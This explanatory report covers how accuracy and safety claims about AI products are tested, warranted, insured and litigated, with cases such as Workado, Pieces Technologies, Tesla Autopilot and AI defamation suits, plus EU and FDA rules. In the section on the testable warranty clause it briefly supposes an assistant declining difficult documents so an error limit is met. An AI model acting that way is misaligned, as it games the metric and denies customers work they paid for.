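A test capable of supporting the claim would have been fairly cheap. Workado could have collected 1,000 texts of the kinds its customers submit, including output from each of the AI models it named. If the tool had misclassified 12 or fewer, Workado could have claimed at least 98% accuracy on that mix at 95% confidence. It would have had to commission the texts or collect them from known authors, because it could not grade the tool on a customer's text without knowing who wrote it.

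Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC published a proposed order in April 2025 and later approved the final order by three votes to none. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". It also requires the company to keep the records that an outside statistician would ask for first: where its test data came from, how it kept training data out of the test, and why the mix of test data suits the expected use.

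Customers may never see the evidence behind an accuracy claim. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement to post a summary of the evidence on the product's web pages, but the agency's summary of the final order doesn't list that requirement. The order also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing.

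### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product and that it had written more than 5.4 million summaries.

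Texas's attorney general alleged that the figure was false or misleading, and the two sides settled in September 2024 without a court ruling on the allegation. The National Law Review notes that state law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but this settlement imposed none. According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), Pieces must disclose how it defines and calculates any such figure, or hire an independent auditor to check it. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its rate accurately.

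To support the claim for summaries at 95% confidence, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no critical hallucinations. It had written 18 times that many, but checking 300,000 at five minutes each would take one clinician more than 12 years of full-time work.

The claim also depends on what the company counts. If a summary contains 20 statements and 1 statement in 100,000 is a critical hallucination, about 1 summary in 5,000 contains one. For a doctor who reads whole summaries, the rate is 20 times the advertised one. The duty to disclose the definition therefore helps, but a hospital still has to do this arithmetic itself.

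### State lawsuits over OpenAI's safety statements

Workado and Pieces at least gave testable figures. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and its complaint opens by quoting a company web page that describes the product as "built with safety in mind". The state responds "Not so", according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). No sample of conversations could settle this dispute, because the phrase describes the company's intentions and sets no limit on failures.

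Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety and also claimed that its product is "trustworthy and reliable". The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence and given dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI repeatedly released models with too little safety testing. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a court order halting tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. California filed its own suit in November, also over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026).

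*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the company promised zero failures, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI knew of serious risks and told users the product was safe.

Individual cases of harm don't show how often a product fails. The states' allegation about testing is easier to check because OpenAI's records should show which tests it ran before each release and what it found. The courts would still have to decide how much testing was adequate.

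The product has also changed. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced a teen version with stronger protections. The states reply that it is far from clear whether the current version is less dangerous. Even if it is, evidence about the old version can show whether OpenAI misled people at the time.

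### Express warranties and disclaimers

A customer who relied on "99.9% accurate" may be able to sue for breach of contract. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose rules on the sale of goods almost every US state has adopted, a seller creates an *express warranty* by making a factual statement or promise about the goods that becomes part of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. A description of the goods can be enough. So can a sample or model shown to the buyer, so a vendor has reason to be careful when it demonstrates a product on hand-picked documents. General praise, which is how a court would probably treat "the smartest assistant on the market", doesn't create a warranty, but "at most one serious error per 1,000 documents" is a factual promise.

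The Code adds an *implied warranty* that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, which a seller can remove with conspicuous wording such as "as is". But if a seller promises 99.9% accuracy in one clause and disclaims it in another, the promise stands unless a court can reconcile the two. Many contracts state that the written document is the whole agreement, which can stop the customer from relying on a figure from a website or a sales meeting. The seller may also limit the remedy, for example to a refund. A customer who cares about the figure should therefore get it into the contract and check what remedy applies if the product misses it.

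These rules apply to goods, which the Code defines as movable things, and lawyers have argued for decades over whether software qualifies. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software is a good, comparing a program on a disk to music on a compact disc. The comparison is weaker for an AI model that runs on the vendor's servers, since the customer never receives a copy. Courts often treat access to such a model as a service, and when a contract combines goods and services, they usually ask which predominates. A model law for software, proposed in 1999, might have settled the question, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted it.

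The classification matters most to customers who negotiated no promise about accuracy. They may have an implied warranty if the assistant is a good, but may have to show that the vendor was careless if it is a service. A written promise of at most one serious error per 1,000 documents is enforceable either way, under the Code or ordinary contract law.

### A testable clause

"99.9% accurate" is a poor contract term even when it binds the vendor. The vendor could mean 99.9% of the fields in each record, which would allow many more faulty documents than the customer expects if the customer takes it to mean 99.9% of whole documents. The parties could also disagree about which documents count, who checks them and over what period.

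A better warranty for the document-reading assistant could read as follows:

1. In each calendar quarter, the assistant will make serious errors on no more than 1 in 1,000 eligible documents.
2. A serious error is a wrong or missing amount, payee, account number or due date in the record that the assistant creates.
3. Eligible documents are all invoices, letters and forms in English or German that the Customer submits as scans of at least 200 dots per inch, including handwritten ones.
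4. After each quarter, an auditor whom both parties have approved draws 10,000 eligible documents at random. Two clerks check each one separately, and a third settles disagreements.
5. The warranty covers version 4.2 and any version that replaces it. The Vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions or its settings, and the auditor draws a separate sample of 10,000 for each version.
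6. If a sample contains more than 15 documents with serious errors, the Vendor refunds the quarter's fees within 30 days.
7. The same refund is due if the assistant declines to read more than 2% of eligible documents.

Without the last term, the vendor could meet the error limit by having the assistant refuse every difficult document. The fifth covers whether an update or retraining affects the warranty, which *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* (Selarnick and Hoffnagle, 2025) advises vendors to settle in advance.

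The auditor samples the same documents that the promise covers, so nobody has to forecast future use. Groups of similar invoices don't invalidate the result, because a random sample of the full quarter's documents still represents that quarter. A clinic that sends only handwritten forms would have those forms audited, and if the assistant failed on 5% of them, the clinic would almost certainly get a refund every quarter.

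The number of errors that triggers the refund determines who bears the risk of an unlucky sample. The table compares the limit of 15 errors with a limit of four, which is the most errors a sample of 10,000 documents can contain and still support the promise at 95% confidence.

| True serious errors per 1,000 documents | Chance of a refund if the limit is 15 | Chance of a refund if the limit is 4 |
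|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.01% | 56% |
| 1 | 5% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 43% | over 99% |
| 2 | 84% | over 99% |

With a limit of 15, the customer gets a refund only when there is strong evidence that the vendor broke its promise. With a limit of four, the vendor has to show that it kept the promise, and it would owe a refund in most quarters even if its assistant made half the permitted number of errors. Most vendors would refuse such a term or charge a lot for it. If the customer accepts the limit of 15, a quarter without a refund is only weak evidence that the assistant met the target.

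Auditing 10,000 documents a quarter costs $10,000 if two clerks each spend a minute per document at $30 an hour. That is reasonable for a customer who pays $100,000 a quarter to process a million documents, but not for one who pays $5,000.

### Insurance for missed targets

A vendor can insure against the cost of refunds. Munich Re's *aiSure* programme covers vendors that give performance warranties, among other customers. One such vendor, Barker, values luxury goods used as collateral for loans. If a valuation is wrong, Barker pays the difference and Munich Re reimburses Barker.

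Mosaic sells insurance cover of up to €15 million with Munich Re. The Royal Gazette reports that the insurer checks whether the model meets the agreed accuracy target by comparing its predictions with real outcomes. Before offering cover, the insurer asks for past predictions and outcomes to see whether the target is realistic. These records are better evidence than a benchmark score if the past cases resemble the customer's.

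Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, offers a similar product. Weldon (2025) writes in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* that a customer would typically have to sue the vendor to get money from an ordinary professional liability policy. Armilla's warranty instead pays when the AI operates outside its agreed limits and causes a financial loss.

A vendor's own guarantee can also count as insurance. Selarnick and Hoffnagle say that a US regulator may require a licence if the guarantee isn't incidental to the vendor's main business or covers events that the vendor doesn't control. They suggest including the guarantee's cost in the product's price and keeping the maximum payment close to that price. A refund of fees fits this advice better than a promise to pay for every loss an error causes.

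### Pricing the promise

The cost of insuring the clause depends on the assistant's failure rate and on how sure the insurer is of it. Suppose the customer pays $100,000 a quarter, and the insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant makes 0.5 serious errors per 1,000 documents, a 15% chance that it makes one, and a 5% chance that it makes two. Using the chances of a refund with a limit of 15 errors, the expected payment per quarter is

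$100,000 × (0.80 × 0.00007 + 0.15 × 0.049 + 0.05 × 0.843) ≈ $4,950

If the insurer adds two-thirds for expenses, profit and reserves, the premium is $8,250 a quarter. About 85% of the expected payment comes from the 5% chance that the assistant is much worse than promised. An insurer that used only the average failure rate, 0.65 per 1,000, would calculate an expected payment of about $120 and charge far too little.

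Testing can reduce the premium by lowering the estimated chance of the bad case. If the assistant first completes 2,995 of the customer's documents without a serious error, the chance that it makes two serious errors per 1,000 documents falls from 5% to less than 0.1%, and the expected payment falls to about $260 a quarter. The test saves the vendor thousands of dollars a quarter, provided the insurer trusts the sampling and grading.

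### What a warranty reveals about a product

In *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance*, Armilla says its warranty gives vendors a credible signal that their product meets the standards they claim. This claim has some merit. Under the clause above, a vendor whose assistant makes 0.5 serious errors per 1,000 documents can expect to refund about $7 a quarter, while one whose assistant makes two can expect to refund $84,000 of its $100,000 in fees. If the second vendor knew its failure rate, it would be foolish to offer the warranty without insurance.

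The signal is much weaker when the payment is small compared with the price. Suppose a vendor charges 10 cents per document and pays $20 for every serious error. The payments average 2 cents per document if the assistant makes one error per 1,000 documents, and 8 cents if it makes four. If running the assistant costs less than 2 cents per document, the vendor makes money at either error rate, so it can offer the same warranty on the less accurate assistant. A customer who loses $5,000 on a mistaken payment recovers only $20 from the vendor.

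Insurance further weakens a warranty as evidence about the product because the vendor no longer pays for most failures. The insurer then has more reason than the vendor to check the product, and the premium reflects its assessment, but customers seldom see the premium. Two vendors could offer identical warranties while one pays ten times as much to insure its own. Since the warranty alone shows only that someone is willing to pay a stated sum when the product fails, a buyer would learn more from the premium and the test results behind it.

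### One fault and many customers

Insurance usually works because customers' losses don't all happen at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 customers who each use a different product, and each has the example's 5% chance of a refund, it should expect about 50 claims a quarter and very rarely more than 70, so it needs about $7 million to be fairly safe.

If all 1,000 customers use the same assistant, the expected cost is still about $5 million, but there is a 5% chance that the assistant makes two serious errors per 1,000 documents. In that case, about 843 customers would claim in the same quarter, for a total of about $84 million. Signing up more customers of the same assistant doesn't spread this risk. Munich Re describes AI errors as systematic, meaning that a model repeats a mistake until someone finds and corrects it.

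Products from different vendors can share a fault too, because many run on the same few large models. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that one model failure could cause thousands of losses among unrelated policyholders. It compares this risk to terrorism or a pandemic, for which ordinary insurance also works badly.

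Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their standard business policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Most existing policies predate the spread of generative AI and are generally thought to cover it, but exclusions could become normal at the next renewals. Specialist cover is growing, but limits reach only about $25 million to $50 million per policyholder.

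Neither an exclusion nor a warranty establishes how safe a product is. CSIS attributes insurers' retreat mainly to missing information, since they can't see which models their customers run or how they control them, and have little data on how often losses occur. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed organisations to verify companies' claims. The database would help insurers estimate how often losses occur only if it also recorded how much each product was used.

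Until insurers have such data, a customer with a valid warranty can still face a large uncovered loss. If the document-reading assistant sends one payment of $500,000 to the wrong account, the audit may well find fewer than 16 errors that quarter, in which case the vendor would owe nothing under the clause. Even a full refund would cover only a fifth of the loss. If the customer's general policy excludes AI, the customer would have to recover the rest from the recipient, sue the vendor or absorb it.

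## Liability for a single injury when the average is good

A business that loses $500,000 because an AI assistant misread an invoice can argue its claim under a contract. A pedestrian injured by a driverless car has no contract with the car's maker, but she can still sue for compensation. The maker may reply that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but even if this is true, it doesn't settle whether she is owed compensation for her injury.

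Suppose a fleet has ten injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 50. The reduction is 80% whether other drivers caused all ten crashes or a single software fault did. A person with 30 years of clean driving who runs a red light is still liable for the damage, and US rules of evidence generally don't let the driver use those years to prove they were careful that day. But the same software design drives every car in the fleet, so its record on other trips is some evidence about the design. How much that evidence counts depends on the legal test.

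### Four legal tests

*Negligence* means a failure to take reasonable care. A court looks at what the maker did, including whether it ran the tests a careful company would have run and how it responded to the results. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If $500,000 of extra testing at dusk has a 40% chance of preventing a $2 million injury, the company should pay for it, because 40% of $2 million is $800,000. This calculation includes only the harm that the extra testing could prevent, not the product's overall failure rate.

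The other tests are for a *defect*, meaning that the product was less safe than the law requires. Under one of them, an item is defective if it departed from its maker's intended design. For example, the maker of a bottle with a hidden crack is liable however careful the factory was. This test fits AI models badly because every copy is the same, but the written requirements could still matter. A single misread invoice is consistent with a design that allows one serious error per 1,000 documents, whereas a car that passes a stopped school bus has broken a rule that it must never do so. Courts have not settled whether breaking such a rule would count as this kind of defect.

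Under the *consumer-expectations* test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Those expectations depend partly on the maker's advertisements, but not on its unpublished test results.

Many US courts decide whether a product's design is defective by comparing it with a safer design that was feasible at the time. Failure rates are directly relevant, but the product's rate must be compared with that of the alternative design rather than that of human drivers. A self-driving car that causes 80% fewer injuries than human drivers could still be defective if a cheap extra sensor would have raised that reduction to 90%.

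The injured person must also show that the safer design would probably have prevented her injury. Suppose it would have prevented six out of ten crashes of this type. Without other evidence, there is a 60% chance that it would have prevented hers. That is enough in a civil case, where a claimant usually has to show only a probability above 50%. If the safer design would have prevented only three of the ten, the chance is 30%, and she needs evidence about her own crash. Engineers could provide some by replaying the car's sensor data through the safer design's software.

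### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for his phone. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a jury awarded $243 million against Tesla in August 2025. The jury held Tesla 33% responsible. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by defence lawyers, $200 million of the award was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

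Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed the manufacturing defect claim before trial but kept the claim that Tesla failed to warn drivers (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). According to a commentary from Marquette Law School, the two main complaints about the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for and that the car did too little to make sure they were paying attention. A jury could accept both without knowing how often Autopilot fails per mile.

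Drivers' expectations of Autopilot also mattered. McGee testified that he thought it would stop the car for obstacles. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, cited Tesla's own survey, in which nearly 7% of respondents believed the name meant the car could drive itself. Her report also noted that Tesla had often said Autopilot makes drivers safer. Even if that was true on average, a driver who heard it might have paid less attention to the road.

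Tesla wanted to show the jury crash tests of three other makers' 2019 cars as evidence that no car of that year could have avoided the crash. In one set of tests, the cars approached a target from behind in their own lane, in daylight, at 25 miles an hour. McGee's car had hit the side of a parked vehicle outside its lane, at night and nearly 40 miles an hour faster. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) excluded those tests because a test that recreates an accident must be substantially similar to it. Tesla's expert therefore had to match the conditions of one night in Key Largo, whereas a tester estimating a failure rate has to match the whole mix of real use.

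Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber and its allies argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) has also filed a brief in support of Tesla. A reversal could limit what a jury may treat as a feasible safer design.

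### Geistfeld's case for testing before sale

Autopilot required a human driver, who took most of the blame, but a driverless car has no driver. The law professor Mark Geistfeld thinks existing law can deal with this, and his *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) gives test results a central role. According to NYU Law's account of the article, some crashes will happen because the operating system malfunctions and others while it works as designed. Under Geistfeld's proposal, the maker is liable for malfunctions, including programming errors, even if it was careful. For the other crashes, the maker has met its duty if it warned of the remaining risk and tests before sale showed that the cars are much safer than human-driven ones.

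He reasons that because one system drives the whole fleet, judging its design means judging all of its driving. A jury sees the person who was hurt but not the people a human driver would have hurt. Suppose engineers could make the cars brake earlier for unclear shapes, which would prevent five pedestrian injuries per 100 million miles but cause 12 injuries in rear-end collisions. An injured pedestrian could point to earlier braking as an obvious improvement, and a jury that looked only at her crash might agree, even though the change would cause seven more injuries than it prevented. A standard based on the whole fleet avoids this mistake and lets makers know in advance what the law requires of them.

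The tests can support this standard better for injuries than for deaths, because measuring deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Another problem is that the warning reaches the buyer or passenger but not the pedestrian. Geistfeld gives bystanders some protection by making a manufacturer liable if its design favours customers over them.

### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

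William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, would base liability on the driving in the particular crash. Their 2023 paper, *Winning the Imitation Game*, proposes a legal fiction called the "computer driver". If an attentive, sober person would have avoided the crash, the computer driver would be negligent and the manufacturer would have to pay.

A cyclist with $20,000 of medical bills can't afford experts to examine a neural network and propose a better one, but lawyers and insurers settle ordinary questions of careless driving every day. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman argues that everyday crashes should go through negligence law and product liability should keep its more usual role.

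In a paper on how safe automated vehicles should be, Koopman and Widen list a lower overall risk than human drivers as one criterion. Avoiding negligent driving is a separate criterion. Another is to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, which a good average can hide.

### One crash judged both ways

Suppose a woman pushes a bicycle across a road at dusk. A driverless car approaches at 30 miles an hour, with a clear view of her from 200 feet away. The software misclassifies her as a roadside object and brakes too late, and the car hits her and breaks her leg. The maker's tests before sale showed that the car caused 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, and the maker published a warning that some crashes would still happen.

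An attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 110 feet to stop from that speed. Under Widen and Koopman's approach, the computer driver was therefore negligent and the woman gets compensation. The main evidence is the car's log of the crash, and the 80% doesn't matter.

Under Geistfeld's approach, the court first has to decide whether the system malfunctioned. If a programmer's mistake caused the software to discard the sensor data, the maker pays here too. If the neural network misjudged an unusual shape, as it did at a low rate in the tests, the maker owes her nothing because of those tests and the warning.

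This distinction is hard to apply to a trained network, which has no faulty line of code and whose makers intended it to recognise everyone. A court could call the same error a malfunction or part of the design, and the woman's compensation would depend on which it chose.

The two approaches differ over who should pay for the mistakes that a good design still makes. Suppose that over 100 million miles the fleet injures 80 people where human drivers would have injured 400, and that an attentive person would have avoided 20 of the 80 injuries. At $100,000 each, compensating those 20 people costs $2 million, or two cents a mile. A maker this safe can afford that, and would pay less as its cars improve. Geistfeld warns persuasively against letting juries redesign cars because of one crash, but Widen and Koopman don't ask juries to do that. For ordinary crashes their approach seems better, mainly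 because it doesn't depend on what counts as a malfunction.

Judging a computer driver by what a human could do also leaves a gap. If the woman had stepped out 60 feet ahead, no human driver could have stopped in time, but a computer that reacted in 0.2 seconds could have, because it would have needed only about 51 feet. A computer driver that hit her anyway would not be negligent by the human standard, so she would have to bring a defect claim and show that a feasible design would have stopped.

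### False statements by AI

Courts in Georgia and Munich have ruled on individual false statements by AI, and they gave very different weight to the developer's efforts to prevent them.

In the Georgia case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that he lost because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the statement, because Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was careless, and because he admitted that he had suffered no harm.

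On negligence, OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no expert. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make false statements was negligent in itself. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. He also considers Walters's claim so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. A better-prepared claimant could ask how often the model invents accusations and what it would have cost to reduce that rate.

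The Munich case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone searched for a publishing house together with a German word for "scam", the overview answered yes and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It had confused the publisher and a related company with other businesses. On 28 May 2026, a regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims (LG München I, 2026). It held that the overview was Google's own statement, since none of the linked pages connected either company with those businesses. Google argued that users could check the links. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every one.

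Google said it would appeal. ASIS International quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information". This may well be true, but it doesn't help a publisher wrongly described as a fraud in an overview.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Walters sued for defamation under Georgia law, which required him to prove at least negligence, so OpenAI's precautions were a defence. The German publishers wanted an order for Google to stop making the claims, which German law grants without proof of fault, and the court awarded no damages. A low failure rate does not satisfy such an order. If people repeated the search 50,000 times and the overview made a banned claim once in 10,000 searches, Google would breach the order about five times. A court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach if it was at fault, so an ordinary filter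 that blocks those claims would be safer than a better model.

German courts also disagree about whose statement an overview is. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair-competition claims. The court reasoned that users recognise the text as a collection of material from other sites, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), considers this reasoning closer to how such searches work. But it doesn't fit the Munich case well, because the damaging connection between the companies in that case did not appear on any of the sites.

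### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has chosen liability without fault for injuries. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and settles an old argument by counting software as a product. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

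The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a payment to the wrong account. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not for money the agent loses.

A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's presentation, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale, and any recall. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as an emergency brake is, the court also considers any failure to do so. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, even if the better one is a newer version of it.

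A low failure rate is relevant to what people are entitled to expect, but statistics can also help the claimant. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators has an abnormally high risk of failure, a court can treat every device in the group as defective without proof that the particular one was faulty. Since all copies of an AI model are identical, a claimant could try the same argument with a model that fails unusually often.

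The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

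The maker can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defence is narrow. Missing a one-in-a-million fault in a test of 3,000 uses does not prove that the fault was undiscoverable, because the test was too small. Under the 1985 rules, Germany's highest civil court refused the defence to the seller of a mineral-water bottle that exploded, because the risk of undetected cracks in bottles was well known. By the same reasoning, a developer could hardly use the defence when its language model invents facts, because that risk is well known too.

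According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for national laws implementing it. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law. Judges must read that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. Older products stay under the old rules, though a major update after the deadline may make one count as a new product.

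A second proposed directive would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over whether to revive such rules.

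### Test records as evidence

Suppose the maker of the car that hit the woman with the bicycle had staged 3,000 crossings at dusk before release, and the car braked too late in 12 of them. Her lawyers could use the test results to show that the maker knew of the danger. If engineers had proposed a repair and managers had released the car without it, the results could also support punitive damages in the United States.

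The record could also help the maker if it shows that the engineers tried the repair, found that it caused more injuries in rear-end collisions than it prevented at crossings, and chose the safer version. This would be good evidence that the maker took reasonable care and that no better design was feasible. It would do little to rebut a claim that the computer driver was negligent in this crash.

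A maker gains little by not testing. In a negligence case, the injured person's lawyers would argue that a careful company would have tested a crossing at dusk, and under the EU directive a product can be defective regardless of what its maker knew. Hiding results is riskier. In another Florida case, a family whose 19-year-old daughter died in a crash says that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family has asked the court for sanctions that would end the case, so Tesla could lose without a trial on whether the car was safe.

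## Test thresholds as a condition of approval

Courts judge a product after it has hurt someone, but some products also need approval before they go on sale. A test with a fixed pass mark seems to suit approval, and some medical software has had to pass one. The EU's AI Act lets the maker set the pass mark, while aviation and vehicle regulators rely heavily on evidence other than failure counts.

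### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company IDx to sell IDx-DR, a device that analyses photographs of the retina and determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist. It was the first device the FDA had authorised to do this without a clinician also interpreting the images.

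IDx set its targets before the trial. The system's sensitivity (the share of patients with more than mild disease whom it flags) had to be at least 85%, and its specificity (the share of other patients whom it clears) at least 82.5%. The FDA then had to decide whether the targets and the results were good enough.

The trial, run at ten primary-care sites, recruited 900 people with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with the eye disease. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, led the study, but a reading centre at the University of Wisconsin determined the correct diagnoses by grading a separate, more detailed set of images. The analysis covered 819 patients.

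| Patients | Number | Correct results | Measured rate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 198 | 173 | 87.4% | 85% |
| Mild disease or none | 621 | 556 | 89.5% | 82.5% |

Both measured rates exceeded their targets, but the evidence for specificity is much stronger. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 92%, so the true figure could be below 85%. Showing at 95% confidence that sensitivity was at least 85% would have required the system to flag about 177 of the 198 patients, four more than it did. The FDA accepted the device anyway, which is defensible for a screening tool used on people who might otherwise get no eye examination.

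The system gave a result 96% of the time, so it didn't reach these rates by rejecting many difficult photographs.

About 24% of the patients analysed had more than mild disease, partly because the trial recruited extra people at high risk. Across all the patients analysed, 73% of the system's positive results were correct. As with the sepsis alarms, that share falls where the disease is rarer, to about 31% in a clinic where 5% of patients have it.

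### Planned updates and monitoring

The trial tested one version of the software. US makers once had to get the FDA's permission before making any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022 the law has let them get approval for some changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*.

Under FDA guidance finalised in 2024 and reissued in 2025, the maker should use such a plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing part includes the pass mark for each change. The plan lets the maker release a new version without another application, but only if the version follows the plan and passes.

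For an eye-screening system, the plan might allow retraining on photographs from a new camera if the new version flags at least 870 of 1,000 fresh images of diseased eyes. That result would support a sensitivity of at least 85% at 95% confidence. A version that also screened for glaucoma would have a new medical purpose and need a separate application.

The maker usually chooses the test images and runs the tests itself, so the FDA has to judge the method before it sees the results. Details of the plan, such as whether the maker has to use fresh images for every update, therefore matter more.

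Once a device is on sale, its maker must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to. The maker must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. These reports can reveal a serious fault, but they rarely give a failure rate. If IDx-DR misses a patient's disease, the patient might not find out for years, and the reports don't include the number of people screened.

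The FDA can order studies of some devices already in use, and draft guidance from January 2025 encourages makers of AI devices to plan for monitoring their performance. But no general US rule requires these makers to keep measuring their products' accuracy after release, even though accuracy can drift as patients and equipment change.

### The AI Act's undefined thresholds

The AI Act applies its main testing duties to systems it classifies as high-risk, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI safety components in many regulated products. An assistant that only enters invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but a version that scored loan applicants would.

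*Article 9* in the European Commission's edition of the EU AI Act requires makers to test high-risk systems before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions for use, along with the metrics used to measure it. Neither article specifies a failure rate, a sample size or a confidence level.

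Suppose the maker of the loan software sets a maximum error rate of 5%. It tests the software on 100 past applications and finds four wrong decisions. The measured error rate is 4%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is 8.9%. Article 9 doesn't specify which of these figures has to meet the threshold. The maker could also have chosen a threshold of 10%, and would then have had to defend it as appropriate.

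The choice of metric matters as much as the threshold. If 5% of applicants fail to repay, software that approves everyone is 95% accurate but useless to a lender. Article 10 of the Act requires the test data to be sufficiently representative, but the maker still selects the data.

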